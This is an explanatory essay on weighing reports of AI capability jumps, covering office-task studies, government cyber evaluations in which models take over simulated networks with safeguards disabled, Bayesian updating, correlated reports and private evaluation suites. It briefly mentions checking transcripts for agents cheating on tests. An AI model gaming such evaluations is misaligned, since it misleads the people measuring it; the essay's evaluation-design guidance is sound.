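Most of this evidence comes from arithmetic, exams and code. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for sudden changes across ordinary office work. If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, an improved model will start to succeed at a narrow band of tasks that earlier models failed, like a crashing wave. If success rates fall only slightly with length, the same improvement will raise them a little on all tasks, like a rising tide.

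The MIT FutureTech researchers took text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They collected up to two realistic examples of each task, gave each example to five of 41 models, and asked people with experience of the work to grade the answers from 1 to 9. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. In March, Mertens and colleagues published preliminary results from over 3,000 tasks and more than 17,000 evaluations. The July version covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 evaluations, with the same main conclusion.

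They found little sign of crashing waves. The models produced an acceptable answer 60% of the time, and this rate was only about seven percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. In roughly half of the job families, length made no statistically significant difference. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They improved at a similar pace on much shorter and much longer tasks.

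When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data on software and research tasks, it was four times as steep. On a curve that steep, making a task ten times as long would lower the success rate from 60% to 34%, rather than to 53%.

Mertens and colleagues ruled out some explanations for the gap. METR's set includes tasks that take a person only seconds, but its curve stayed steep without them. People may have misjudged how long the office tasks take, which would flatten the curve for those tasks, but their estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of more than five to explain the whole gap. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work matters more. METR's tasks tend to have a definite right answer, such as finding a subtle bug, while many of the office tasks have several acceptable ones.

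The design of the office tasks may also have removed much of the threshold effect. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the model replied once, in at most 700 words, without having to open files, run programs or talk to anyone. A report that takes a person two days may then need hardly more dependent steps from a model than a letter that takes an hour, so n barely grows with the length of the job. But an agent working through a large program faces a long chain of steps, and METR's steeper curve probably describes that work better.

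Individual tasks can also change suddenly while the average rises gradually. Suppose models either always fail or always succeed at each of 100 tasks, and ten of the tasks switch from failure to success every year. The average rises smoothly by ten points a year, about as fast as in this study, but a person who cares about one task sees it go from never working to always working. The study shows that the tasks didn't all switch at once, but it can't show how abruptly each one did, because only five models attempted each example.

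The study ends before the releases of November 2025, so it can't test the reports about them. METR's steeper curve doesn't imply a change within a month either. According to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), METR's evidence shows models going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years".

Progress in the MIT study looks faster than in most other research when it is measured by task length. The length of task that the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. But success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that doubling the length lowers them by only about two percentage points. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, since a reader who saw only the doubling time could easily mistake gradual progress for a sudden jump.

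### Two simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured performance on one long task with both partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring. The task, called The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. All-or-nothing scoring would have shown no progress over those eighteen months, because no model finished the task.

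With ten times as much computation, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 under the same limit and completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Six more steps on average is a clear improvement, but the change from no complete attacks to three is much more likely to attract attention.

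The figures also show that the 32 steps weren't equally hard. If three of the ten attempts reached step 32 and the overall average was 22, the seven failures averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos seems to have either got stuck about where Opus 4.6 did or finished the task. A few difficult steps in the middle would explain this better than the same risk of error at every step.

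The change was much sharper on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger defences and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

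This is excellent evidence of what the two Astra models can do under the test's conditions. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 74%. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. The runs therefore show that the models can take over such a network from a foothold inside it, but don't show whether they can break in from outside.

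The results also show that a threshold for this network lies between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The setup error doesn't explain the difference between the models if Sol started with the same access. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts, so the threshold depends on the test's limits as well as on the model.

It is harder to say whether GPT-6 Astra also broke the trend. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported an estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Even if Sol's true success rate on Zero Energy was 25% and GPT-6 Astra's was only 75%, mistakes per step would have had to become almost five times rarer under the p^n formula. That is about eleven months of progress at the estimated pace, but the two models came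 out about two months apart.

If the formula fits, steady progress at the old rate is therefore a poor explanation. It may not fit, because one difficult discovery could have opened up the rest of the network. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. An agent could also keep trying, because there were no defenders to punish failed ideas. If an agent has 50 independent ideas and needs only one to work, raising each idea's chance of working from 1% to 5% raises the agent's chance of success from 39% to 92%.

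Easier tests show much smaller differences between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on short, single-skill challenges rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in avoiding detection. Sol was already close to the maximum in the first two categories, so they could hardly have shown a large jump. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, still concluded from its full set of tests that cyber capability had risen sharply.

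Other evidence also suggests that the old trend was too slow. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded it, though the AI Security Institute thought it unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun. The institute has since raised its forecasts several times. The Zero Energy results also point to faster progress, but they can't be used to estimate a new rate because they cover only three models from one company and there is no measure of how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

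A company defending its network would need to respond just as quickly whether the models had improved suddenly or steadily. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and that its chief executive had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 to take it over. If an attacker had a foothold and a model without safeguards, a company with similar defences and nobody watching its network would have gone from safe against Sol to exposed within about two months.

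A firm may start delegating a whole class of jobs to an AI agent in the month when the agent's success rate passes 50%, and then have to change how it staffs, checks and charges for that work. Its employees could correctly report that the agent had suddenly become useful, even if the model had improved no faster that month than in any other.

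## How far a report should move a forecast

How far a report should move a forecast depends on how much more likely the report would be if its claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. It is simplest to use with odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a patient whose odds of being sick are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the patient tests positive, the odds become 3 to 4, and the chance of being sick rises from 20% to 43%.

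### Enthusiastic posts and a test result

Suppose that one release in five is a capability jump, so the odds that the next release is a jump are 1 to 4. Many enthusiastic posts about it then appear on social media. If this happens after 95% of jumps and 60% of ordinary releases, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, and the probability of a jump rises from 20% to 28%. Now suppose that someone reruns a fixed task suite instead and gets a score well above the trend. If 70% of jumps and 7% of ordinary releases would produce such a score, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the probability rises from 20% to 71%.

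All these inputs are illustrative. The table also shows what should happen when the evidence fails to appear.

| Evidence | Chance after a jump | Chance after an ordinary release | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a jump (starting from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of enthusiastic posts | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| No flood | 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 3% |
| Score well above the trend | 70% | 7% | 10 | 71% |
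| No such score | 30% | 93% | 0.32 | 7% |

A high score on the suite is much better evidence of a jump than a flood of posts, because ordinary releases seldom score high. But the suite misses 30% of jumps, while the posts miss only 5%, so on these figures silence after a major release would be stronger evidence against a jump than a disappointing score.

The most important input for the posts is the 60% chance that a flood of them follows an ordinary release. Selective posting, high expectations and a better harness can all produce enthusiasm without a jump. If a flood follows 90% of ordinary releases, it raises the probability of a jump only to 21%, but if it follows 30% of them, it raises the probability to 44%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* applies the rule to medical tests, where doctors can learn the false positive rate by testing people they know to be healthy.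 Someone could estimate the rate for AI by counting how many releases that later turned out to be ordinary were followed by a flood of posts.

The starting odds matter too. Someone who starts at 50% for a jump should go to 61% after the posts and 91% after the test. People who agree on the strength of the evidence can still disagree about how likely it is that the release was a jump, because they started with different odds.

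A forecast may change only modestly even when the probability of a jump changes a lot. Suppose a forecaster expects some milestone in three years if the release was a jump and in four years if it wasn't. Before any evidence comes in, the probability-weighted average is 3.8 years. The posts bring the expected date forward by about one month, and the test result by about six.

A forecaster who publishes a large revision just after a release may be basing it mostly on earlier evidence. When a reader asked a forecaster at Redwood Research whether he had reacted too strongly to GPT-5, he answered that most of the change hadn't come from GPT-5, and that its release had prompted him to write up his revisions for the year. Anyone who had already taken the year's news into account would have counted much of that news twice by treating his revision as new evidence.

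### Why a hundred reports may count as three

Reports about a new model are far from independent, so multiplying the odds again for each one overstates the evidence. Even with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 each, a hundred independent reports would multiply the odds by 1.2^100, or about 80 million, leaving no reasonable doubt about the jump.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n measurements have the same correlation r with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent measurements:

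effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Education researchers use the denominator to plan their studies. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains that students in the same seminar group tend to resemble one another, so a study that assigns whole groups to a teaching method needs more students than one that assigns them individually.

With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred reports count as about three. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many people post.

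| Reports | Effective number if r = 0.05 | Effective number if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

If the hundred reports count as 3.3 independent ones, they multiply the odds by roughly 1.2^3.3, or 1.8, and raise the probability of a jump from 20% to 31%. This is an approximation, since posts aren't measurements with equal correlations, and the correlation of 0.3 is a guess. But the low ceiling is a general result. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the upper bounds on how much we can learn from dependent sources "tend to be remarkably low".

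In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effect in AI models acting as judges. Nine models from seven families each decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% or so that independent judges would have reached. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

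Kohli measured the correlation between errors, which is also what matters for anecdotal reports. A hundred programmers might all praise a model because it is better, so their agreement is a problem only if something they share would have led them to praise it anyway. Everyone who used Claude Code in the same week had the same harness, default settings and faults. If an improved harness made the model look better, it did so for all of them, and collecting more of their reports won't reveal that the model got credit for the harness's improvement.

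People who write these reports also read one another. Fowler's note on the November 2025 releases quotes Willison's remark about models crossing an invisible capability line, so the two can't count as separate discoveries. Fowler's page also adds some evidence of its own, a first-hand account from a programmer with almost forty years of experience who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which people who could see others' predictions made more similar predictions, which can make the group less accurate.

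On social media the copying can happen several times over. In *lc's shortform*, the pseudonymous founder of a security company complains that even careful people end up passing on false claims on Twitter. A commenter on the shortform describes how this happens with AI news. Unknown accounts post a claim without evidence, a few people share it without thinking, and others then take the sharing as a sign that the claim has some basis. Forecasters may also consult the same chatbot about what the news means. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately ask one authoritative source.

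Readers are bad at allowing for reports that share a source. In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* found that people were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement came from one original source as when it came from several independent ones, an error economists call correlation neglect. According to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), groups often learn more when members rely heavily on their own evidence, even out of overconfidence. So a stubborn programmer who ignores the excitement and posts only what happened on her own project helps other readers.

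One report whose errors are independent of the others can add more evidence than a hundred more correlated reports. If a hundred reports have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they count as about 3.26 independent reports. A second hundred of the same kind raises that total by only 0.04, while a single independent report raises it by 1. Such a report might come from someone in another field, using another harness, who tried the model before reading about it.

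### When one report is strong evidence

A single report is strong evidence when it would be hard to produce if the claim were false. The easiest case is a claim that AI has done something at least once, with a result that anyone can inspect. In autumn 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools to the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, posted that he had already made 22 fixes and explained how to look them up. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, searched the public code and found 49 completed changes.

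Several other things make Stenberg's report convincing. He had long complained about worthless AI-written bug reports, so he wasn't looking for a reason to praise the technology. The project also had something close to a record of earlier failures, because it constantly ran a range of conventional tools and fixed everything they flagged. One memory leak on the list had gone unnoticed for over a decade, although it was easy to see. Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) also gives a rough denominator, since the first list had more than 200 entries and led to about 50 fixes. The rest were false alarms, trivial, or points on which the maintainers disagreed.

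The report is strong evidence that AI tools can find real faults that other tools had missed, because it is hard to see how the events it describes could have happened otherwise. It is much weaker evidence of a jump in capability, and Stenberg himself called the tools more evolution than revolution. The same report can have a very large likelihood ratio for one claim and a ratio close to 1 for another.

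Success on a task named in advance is better evidence of a jump than success on a task chosen afterwards. Suppose a user has 50 hard tasks, and a model has an independent 5% chance of doing each one after ordinary progress and a 30% chance after a jump. The user will almost certainly have a success to post after a jump, but the chance is 92% even after ordinary progress, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. If the user had named one of the 50 beforehand and the model did it, the ratio would be 6.

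Knowing the number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time after a jump and 30% of the time otherwise, and a user makes 20 attempts, of which 12 succeed. The full count has a likelihood ratio of

(0.6/0.3)^12 × (0.4/0.7)^8 ≈ 47

If the user says only that the model succeeded at least once, the ratio is practically 1, because 20 attempts would nearly always include a success at either rate. The user could have made the report far more useful, without any more testing, by giving the number of attempts and the number of successes.

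A report is also stronger if the person had already failed at the same task, though one failure isn't enough, because a single failure with the old model followed by a single success with the new one may be luck. If both models succeed half the time, that sequence comes up in a quarter of cases. If nothing has changed and the attempts are independent, the chance of five failures followed by five successes is at most 1 in 1,024.

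A report of success deserves some extra weight if it comes from someone who was trying to make the model fail, since that person would gladly have reported a failure. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the programmer Max Woolf described trying to "break this damn model" by giving Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 complex tasks that would have taken him months. The models kept doing the tasks correctly. He also complained that nobody could say publicly how much better the new models were without sounding like a promoter. His report would be even stronger if he had listed the tasks and counted how many the models got right.

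### What anecdotes are good for

Anecdotes usually arrive first. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting*, posted on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog in February 2026, quoted an account of early tests in which Opus 4.6 quickly found serious vulnerabilities without special tools or prompts, by reading code and past fixes much as a human researcher would. This was too little to support a precise forecast, but anyone who took it as a warning would have been better prepared when Claude Mythos Preview came out that spring.

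Weak early evidence can be worth acting on. Suppose a careful, reliable test costs a company $500, and learning of a jump a month sooner would be worth $2,000. The test is then worth running whenever the probability of a jump is above 25%. A flood of posts that raises the company's estimate from 20% to 28% hardly changes the forecast, but it is worth reading because the company should now run the test instead of waiting.

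Anecdotes also cover work that has no good tests. Many tests of security skill give a model a short piece of code, or a small application and a stated goal. But a professional has to navigate a large body of code, work out what its developers meant to protect, and notice where the protection fails. Many other jobs also depend on local knowledge that no benchmark includes, and a competent person's account may be the only evidence of how well a model does them.

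Users can also notice faults that tests miss. The complaints about Claude in 2025 and spring 2026 helped Anthropic find problems that its own evaluations had not caught, because thousands of people doing ordinary work used the model under more conditions than a benchmark could cover.

### A report of stagnation from 2025

The same questions apply to reports that progress has stopped. In March 2025, lc argued in a post on the forum LessWrong that recent progress in AI models "feels mostly like bullshit". lc had co-founded ZeroPath, a company that uses AI models to find security flaws in software, and had worked on its product since June 2024. When the company replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that summer, scores on its internal tests rose at once. The next two versions of Claude brought a small gain and then a smaller one. Nothing else the company tried, including OpenAI's new reasoning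 models, made a significant difference to the scores or helped its developers find more bugs.

This report was better than most. lc had tried nearly every major release on the same kind of work, and had hesitated to publish because the result might reflect badly on the company. Public benchmarks didn't cover this work well, so their rising scores couldn't show whether lc was right.

But other causes could have produced the same result. lc wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already begun to saturate the internal tests, meaning scores were getting too close to the maximum to separate better models. The company had also built its harness around earlier models. Another security tester agreed with lc in the comments, but admitted they hadn't properly adapted their prompts to OpenAI's reasoning models, which seemed to need different ones. And lc gave no scores, so readers couldn't tell how much room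 for improvement remained.

lc added that founders of other AI start-ups had mostly had the same experience. They worked in different industries, which helps, but they were all plugging the same few models into products built for older ones, and they were talking to one another. A consultant in the same discussion had seen the opposite. Over about six months, AI tools at the consultant's firm had gone from a modest aid to automating around half of the work.

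The likelihood ratio depends on which claim the post is meant to support. For the claim that new models had stopped helping products like lc's, suppose the post was 90% likely if this was true and 30% likely if saturated tests or an old harness were to blame. The ratio is 3, and someone who started at 20% should go to 43%. The post is much weaker evidence that AI progress had slowed everywhere. With so many start-ups trying new models, suppose there was a 75% chance that some founder would write such a post even if progress was continuing. If the chance was 90% when progress had slowed, the ratio is only 1.2, and 20% becomes 23%. These figures are illustrative too. lc went from the first claim to something close to the second, writing that the gains AI companies reported did not reflect "economic usefulness or generality". After questions from readers, lc agreed that Claude 3.7 had been an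 improvement, though an underwhelming one, and edited the post.

Later evidence went against the general claim. In August 2025, five months after the post, curl received its first accurate security report that seemed to come from AI. The list that impressed Stenberg that autumn came largely from ZeroPath's own tool. A reader later asked on the original post whether things had changed since Opus 4.5. The answer was "Completely different", and it described the vulnerabilities that the latest Codex models were finding as "crazy". In 2026 LWN's *Firefox* reported that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview.

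lc may still have been right about the company's tests in March 2025, and ZeroPath's later success may not have come from better models. lc had credited the scanner's earlier improvement to ordinary engineering. In the company's own account, *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, Walker (2026) argues that the harness matters more than the model, though ZeroPath sells a harness and so has an interest in that conclusion.

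### One flaw in curl

Walker's title refers to another negative report. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them. They accepted one, of low severity, rejected three as false alarms and classified the fifth as an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", but acknowledged that it might do much better on other software.

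Here the task, the findings and the verdict are all clear, and the judge was an outsider. But other AI tools had already searched curl. Over the previous eight to ten months they had led to 200 to 300 fixes, probably including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. If they had removed nine-tenths of the flaws that any tool could find, a perfect scanner would have found only a ninth as many as they did. Mythos was therefore likely to find few flaws whether or not it was much better than its predecessors, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

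Walker's comparison of nearly 170 fixed issues from Rogers's work with one vulnerability from Mythos has the same flaw. It also counts bugs of every kind for Rogers but only vulnerabilities for Mythos, whose scan found about twenty other bugs. Rogers had also used AI scanners other than ZeroPath's. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* treats the curl result as real but not decisive, because Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks had reported the opposite.

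The 271 fixes in the Firefox report are excellent evidence that Mythos can find vulnerabilities in a large, well-tested program. Firefox's developers also wrote that computers had been "completely incapable of doing this a few months ago", but curl's experience in 2025 suggests otherwise. AI tools were already finding real flaws by reading source code, though they weren't as good at it. A reader could accept almost completely the developers' claim that Mythos has this ability and still give little weight to their account of how suddenly the ability arrived.

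### Questions to put to a report

1. Does the report claim that something happened once, that it usually happens, or that progress has sped up? The answer fixes the claim whose odds are to change.
2. How often have similar claims about earlier releases turned out to be true? This gives the starting odds.
3. If the claim were true, how likely is it that someone would have made this report? This is the top of the likelihood ratio.
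4. How likely is the same report if the claim is false, given the number of attempts, the choice of task, the harness and the reporter's interests? This is the bottom of the ratio, and usually the figure that matters most.
5. What does the report share with others already counted, such as a source, a product or a week of publicity? This determines the correlation r, and with it how many independent reports the whole collection is worth.

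## Building a task suite and rerunning it on each release

Anyone who keeps records of past work can use them to build a fixed task suite. The main difficulty is choosing the tasks. Most people would naturally save only the ones a model got wrong, which makes the next model look better than it is.

### Choosing tasks without looking at the results

In his note on Opus 4.5, Willison advised people to save tasks that models fail and retry them on later models, a tip he got from Ethan Mollick. He also wanted AI companies to publish prompts that failed on their previous model and succeeded on the new one. Both practices are good for finding interesting tasks but bad for measuring improvement.

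Suppose someone tries a model once on each of 120 tasks. The model always solves 40 of them, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the rest. On average it will fail 60 tasks, the 40 it never solves and 20 of those it solves half the time. If the person keeps only these 60 and runs the same model again, it will solve about ten of them. The score rises from 0% to 17%, although the model hasn't changed.

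Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people pick a group for its extreme result, its next result is usually closer to the average, because the luck that helped produce the first one doesn't repeat. The last column of the table shows a slightly better model, which solves the middle 40 tasks 75% of the time instead of 50%.

| Tasks kept after the first run | Old model, first run | Old model, second run | Better model |
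|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| The 60 failures | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| The 60 successes | 100% | 83% | 92% |

Someone who kept only the failures would report a rise of 25 points, three times the true gain of eight. If they had kept only the successes, perhaps as a set of favourite prompts, they would see the score fall from 100% to 92% and report that the better model was worse. Running the old model again corrects both errors. The last two columns differ by about eight points in every row, so saved failures are still usable if both models get a fresh attempt at them.

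It is better to choose tasks by a rule that ignores how any model did on them. A programmer could list every job finished in the past year and pick 60 with a random number generator. If a job can't be repeated, for example because nobody kept the starting files, the programmer should note the reason and draw another. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, also bases each task on real work by an experienced professional. A sample of one person's jobs is much narrower, but it is closer to what that person wants to know.

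The tasks should range widely in difficulty. One way is to sort the jobs by how long they took a person and draw 15 from each of four bands, such as under an hour, one to four hours, four hours to two days, and longer. Because these are human times, a model's lucky results don't affect which jobs are selected. The longest band should include some jobs far beyond current models, or models will soon complete nearly every task and the suite will no longer measure improvement.

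A task that both models solve, or both fail, doesn't show which is better. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu (2026) describes this problem in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark of about 100 tasks. Testers run each task four times, and on most tasks the best models succeed either every time or never. The ranking therefore depends on the few remaining tasks, and Luu points out that replacing a few tasks could reverse it.

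Similar tasks provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, just as reports that share a source provide less than independent reports. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty. It therefore makes sense to limit how many tasks come from one project.

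### Fixing the rules before the first run

Evaluators should write the grading rule before anyone sees a model's answer. For a software repair, the rule might require that all the old tests and a new test for the fault pass, and that no unrelated files have changed. For a report, it might list ten facts and calculations and set a minimum number that must be right. Grading the original human solution is a useful check, because if it fails, either the rule or the solution is wrong.

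Evaluators also have to choose between all-or-nothing grading and partial credit before they calculate any scores. Someone who calculates both scores and then decides which to report can more easily show or hide a jump.

Tasks and answers should stay private to avoid contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Contamination can favour the newer model. According to Willison, Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5's knowledge as reliable up to January 2025 and Opus 4.5's up to March, so Opus 4.5 was more likely to know a fix published in February. Tasks drawn from unpublished work avoid this problem if the owner also turns off any setting that lets the AI company train on submitted data.

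Keeping the tasks private makes the results harder for others to check, but the owner can still publish the selection rule, the grading rule and a pass or fail for every task. The owner can also publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the task files. The hash reveals nothing useful about the tasks, but an auditor who is later shown the files can use it to confirm that they are the originals.

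When a new model comes out, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the harness version, effort level, time limit, spending limit and number of runs per task, and write them down with the statistical test.
2. Run the old model again beside the new one, mixing the two in random order. Last spring's score for the old model may reflect a fault or a default setting that has since changed.
3. Start every run from a clean copy of the files, so that no agent can find an earlier agent's work.
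4. Count every run. If a run fails because the tester's own computer crashed, repeat it under a rule that applies to both models.
5. Remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before anyone grades them.
6. Log the date, exact model identifier, settings, full transcript, cost, time taken and grade of each run.

Testers must fix the number of runs in advance because it is tempting to stop after a good one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls a single run "one draw" and warns against picking the best run after seeing the results. A tester who reports the new model's best score from three runs should also report the old model's best of three, but comparing their averages is better.

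The log can catch mistakes about which model was used. Max Bittker, who runs a start-up that builds training environments for AI, told Luu how easily people praise a new model and then discover that they were still using the old one. The log should also record when a model refused a task, because a refusal and a failed attempt both score zero but mean different things. It also helps to read a few of the strangest transcripts, as Luu did to make sure that agents hadn't cheated.

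Running every model at its highest effort level doesn't always give the best results. In Luu's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna did steadily worse on one task as its effort level rose, and steadily better on another. Results from a single level chosen in advance, ideally the one the owner normally uses, are easier to interpret than the best result from several levels.

With 60 tasks, three runs per task and two models, each release requires 360 runs. Luu puts the cost of one high-effort run on a small programming task at around $10, so testing each release would cost about $3,600. Someone paying for the runs themselves might prefer one run per task, for about $1,200, or a lower effort level.

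### Comparing 24 successes with 33

Suppose the old model solves 24 of the 60 tasks and the new one solves 33, with one run each. The score has risen from 40% to 55%, but how strongly this suggests the new model is better depends on which tasks each model solved.

| | New model solves | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model solves | 19 | 5 |
| Old model fails | 14 | 22 |

The models had the same result on 41 tasks, so those tasks don't show which is better. On the other 19, the new model won 14 and the old one won 5. If the models were equally good, each of these 19 tasks would be equally likely to favor either model. We can then calculate how often 19 fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5.

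There are 2^19, or 524,288, equally likely sequences of 19 tosses. The old model wins five or fewer in

1 + 19 + 171 + 969 + 3,876 + 11,628 = 16,664

of them, or 3.2%. A split of 14 to 5 in the old model's favour would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this to get p = 0.064. Statisticians know it as the exact version of McNemar's test. Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven in about one comparison in 16.

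Researchers commonly ask for a p-value below 0.05, and this result just misses. That threshold is arbitrary, but the evidence is weak by other standards too. Suppose a better model's long-run share of wins among the disagreements could be anywhere from half to all, with every value equally likely. The 14 to 5 split is then about four times as probable if the new model is better as it is if the two are equal. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the new model was better should raise that to about 81%.

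Keeping the result for each task makes the comparison more powerful, because the paired test can then remove the differences in difficulty that affected both models alike. Someone with only the totals, 24 and 33, would have to treat the scores as if they came from different sets of tasks, and a standard test would then give a p-value of about 0.10.

The choice of paired test also matters. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error of the average difference. Here the average difference is 15 points and its standard error is about seven, which gives p ≈ 0.03. But this method assumes the average follows a bell curve, which is safe only for large samples. *Position* (2025) warns in its subtitle against relying on that assumption with fewer than a few hundred data points, and offers a Bayesian analysis of the same four-way table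 instead.

The exact test is usually slightly too cautious with so few disagreements, so the best p-value is probably between 0.03 and 0.06. The written plan should specify which test to use, because a tester who tries both and reports the one that falls below 0.05 has chosen the conclusion.

A very small suite can't produce a p-value below 0.05. Even if the new model wins every disagreement, five disagreements give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031. Since models usually agree on most tasks, a suite of ten will rarely produce six or more disagreements.

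The test shows only whether the new model is better than the old one, which is a much weaker claim than that there was a jump. Using Miller's standard error, the true gain could plausibly be anything from one point to 29. If earlier releases had each gained about ten points on this suite, the result would fit an ordinary release well. The owner can measure those earlier gains by running several older models too, as long as their developers still offer them.

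Testing every release also creates more chances for a false alarm. If ten releases in a row brought no improvement, and each had a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck, the chance that at least one would appear to improve is about 40%. The tester should therefore repeat the runs after a surprising result, and report the second set even if the gain disappears.

### More runs or more tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much luck affects a coding agent's score. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing had changed between runs.

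Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. In one example, two runs of the same model produced identical reasoning for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place, and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

The standard deviation from run to run, a measure of how widely scores scatter, was typically 1.5 points with 500 tasks. With 60 similar tasks it would be about 4.3 points, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Setting the temperature to zero isn't a good solution. Scores still varied, and the coding model DeepSWE-preview (not the DeepSWE benchmark) fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the harnesses. Miller also advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because the tester would then be measuring a different system from the one people use.

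Running each task several times is better, but it removes only some of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More runs reduce the first, but only more tasks reduce the second. Miller combines the two in a formula for the number of tasks a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at p < 0.05, it is

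n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, written as a fraction, and K is the number of runs per task for each model. σ² is the variance between runs of the same task, and appears once for each model. ω² measures how much the models' true difference varies from task to task. It is zero if the new model is ten points better on every task, and large if the new model is much better on some tasks and worse on others.

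Both variances have to come from earlier data or a guess. In one of Miller's examples, ω² is 1/9 and σ² is 1/6. With those values and 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

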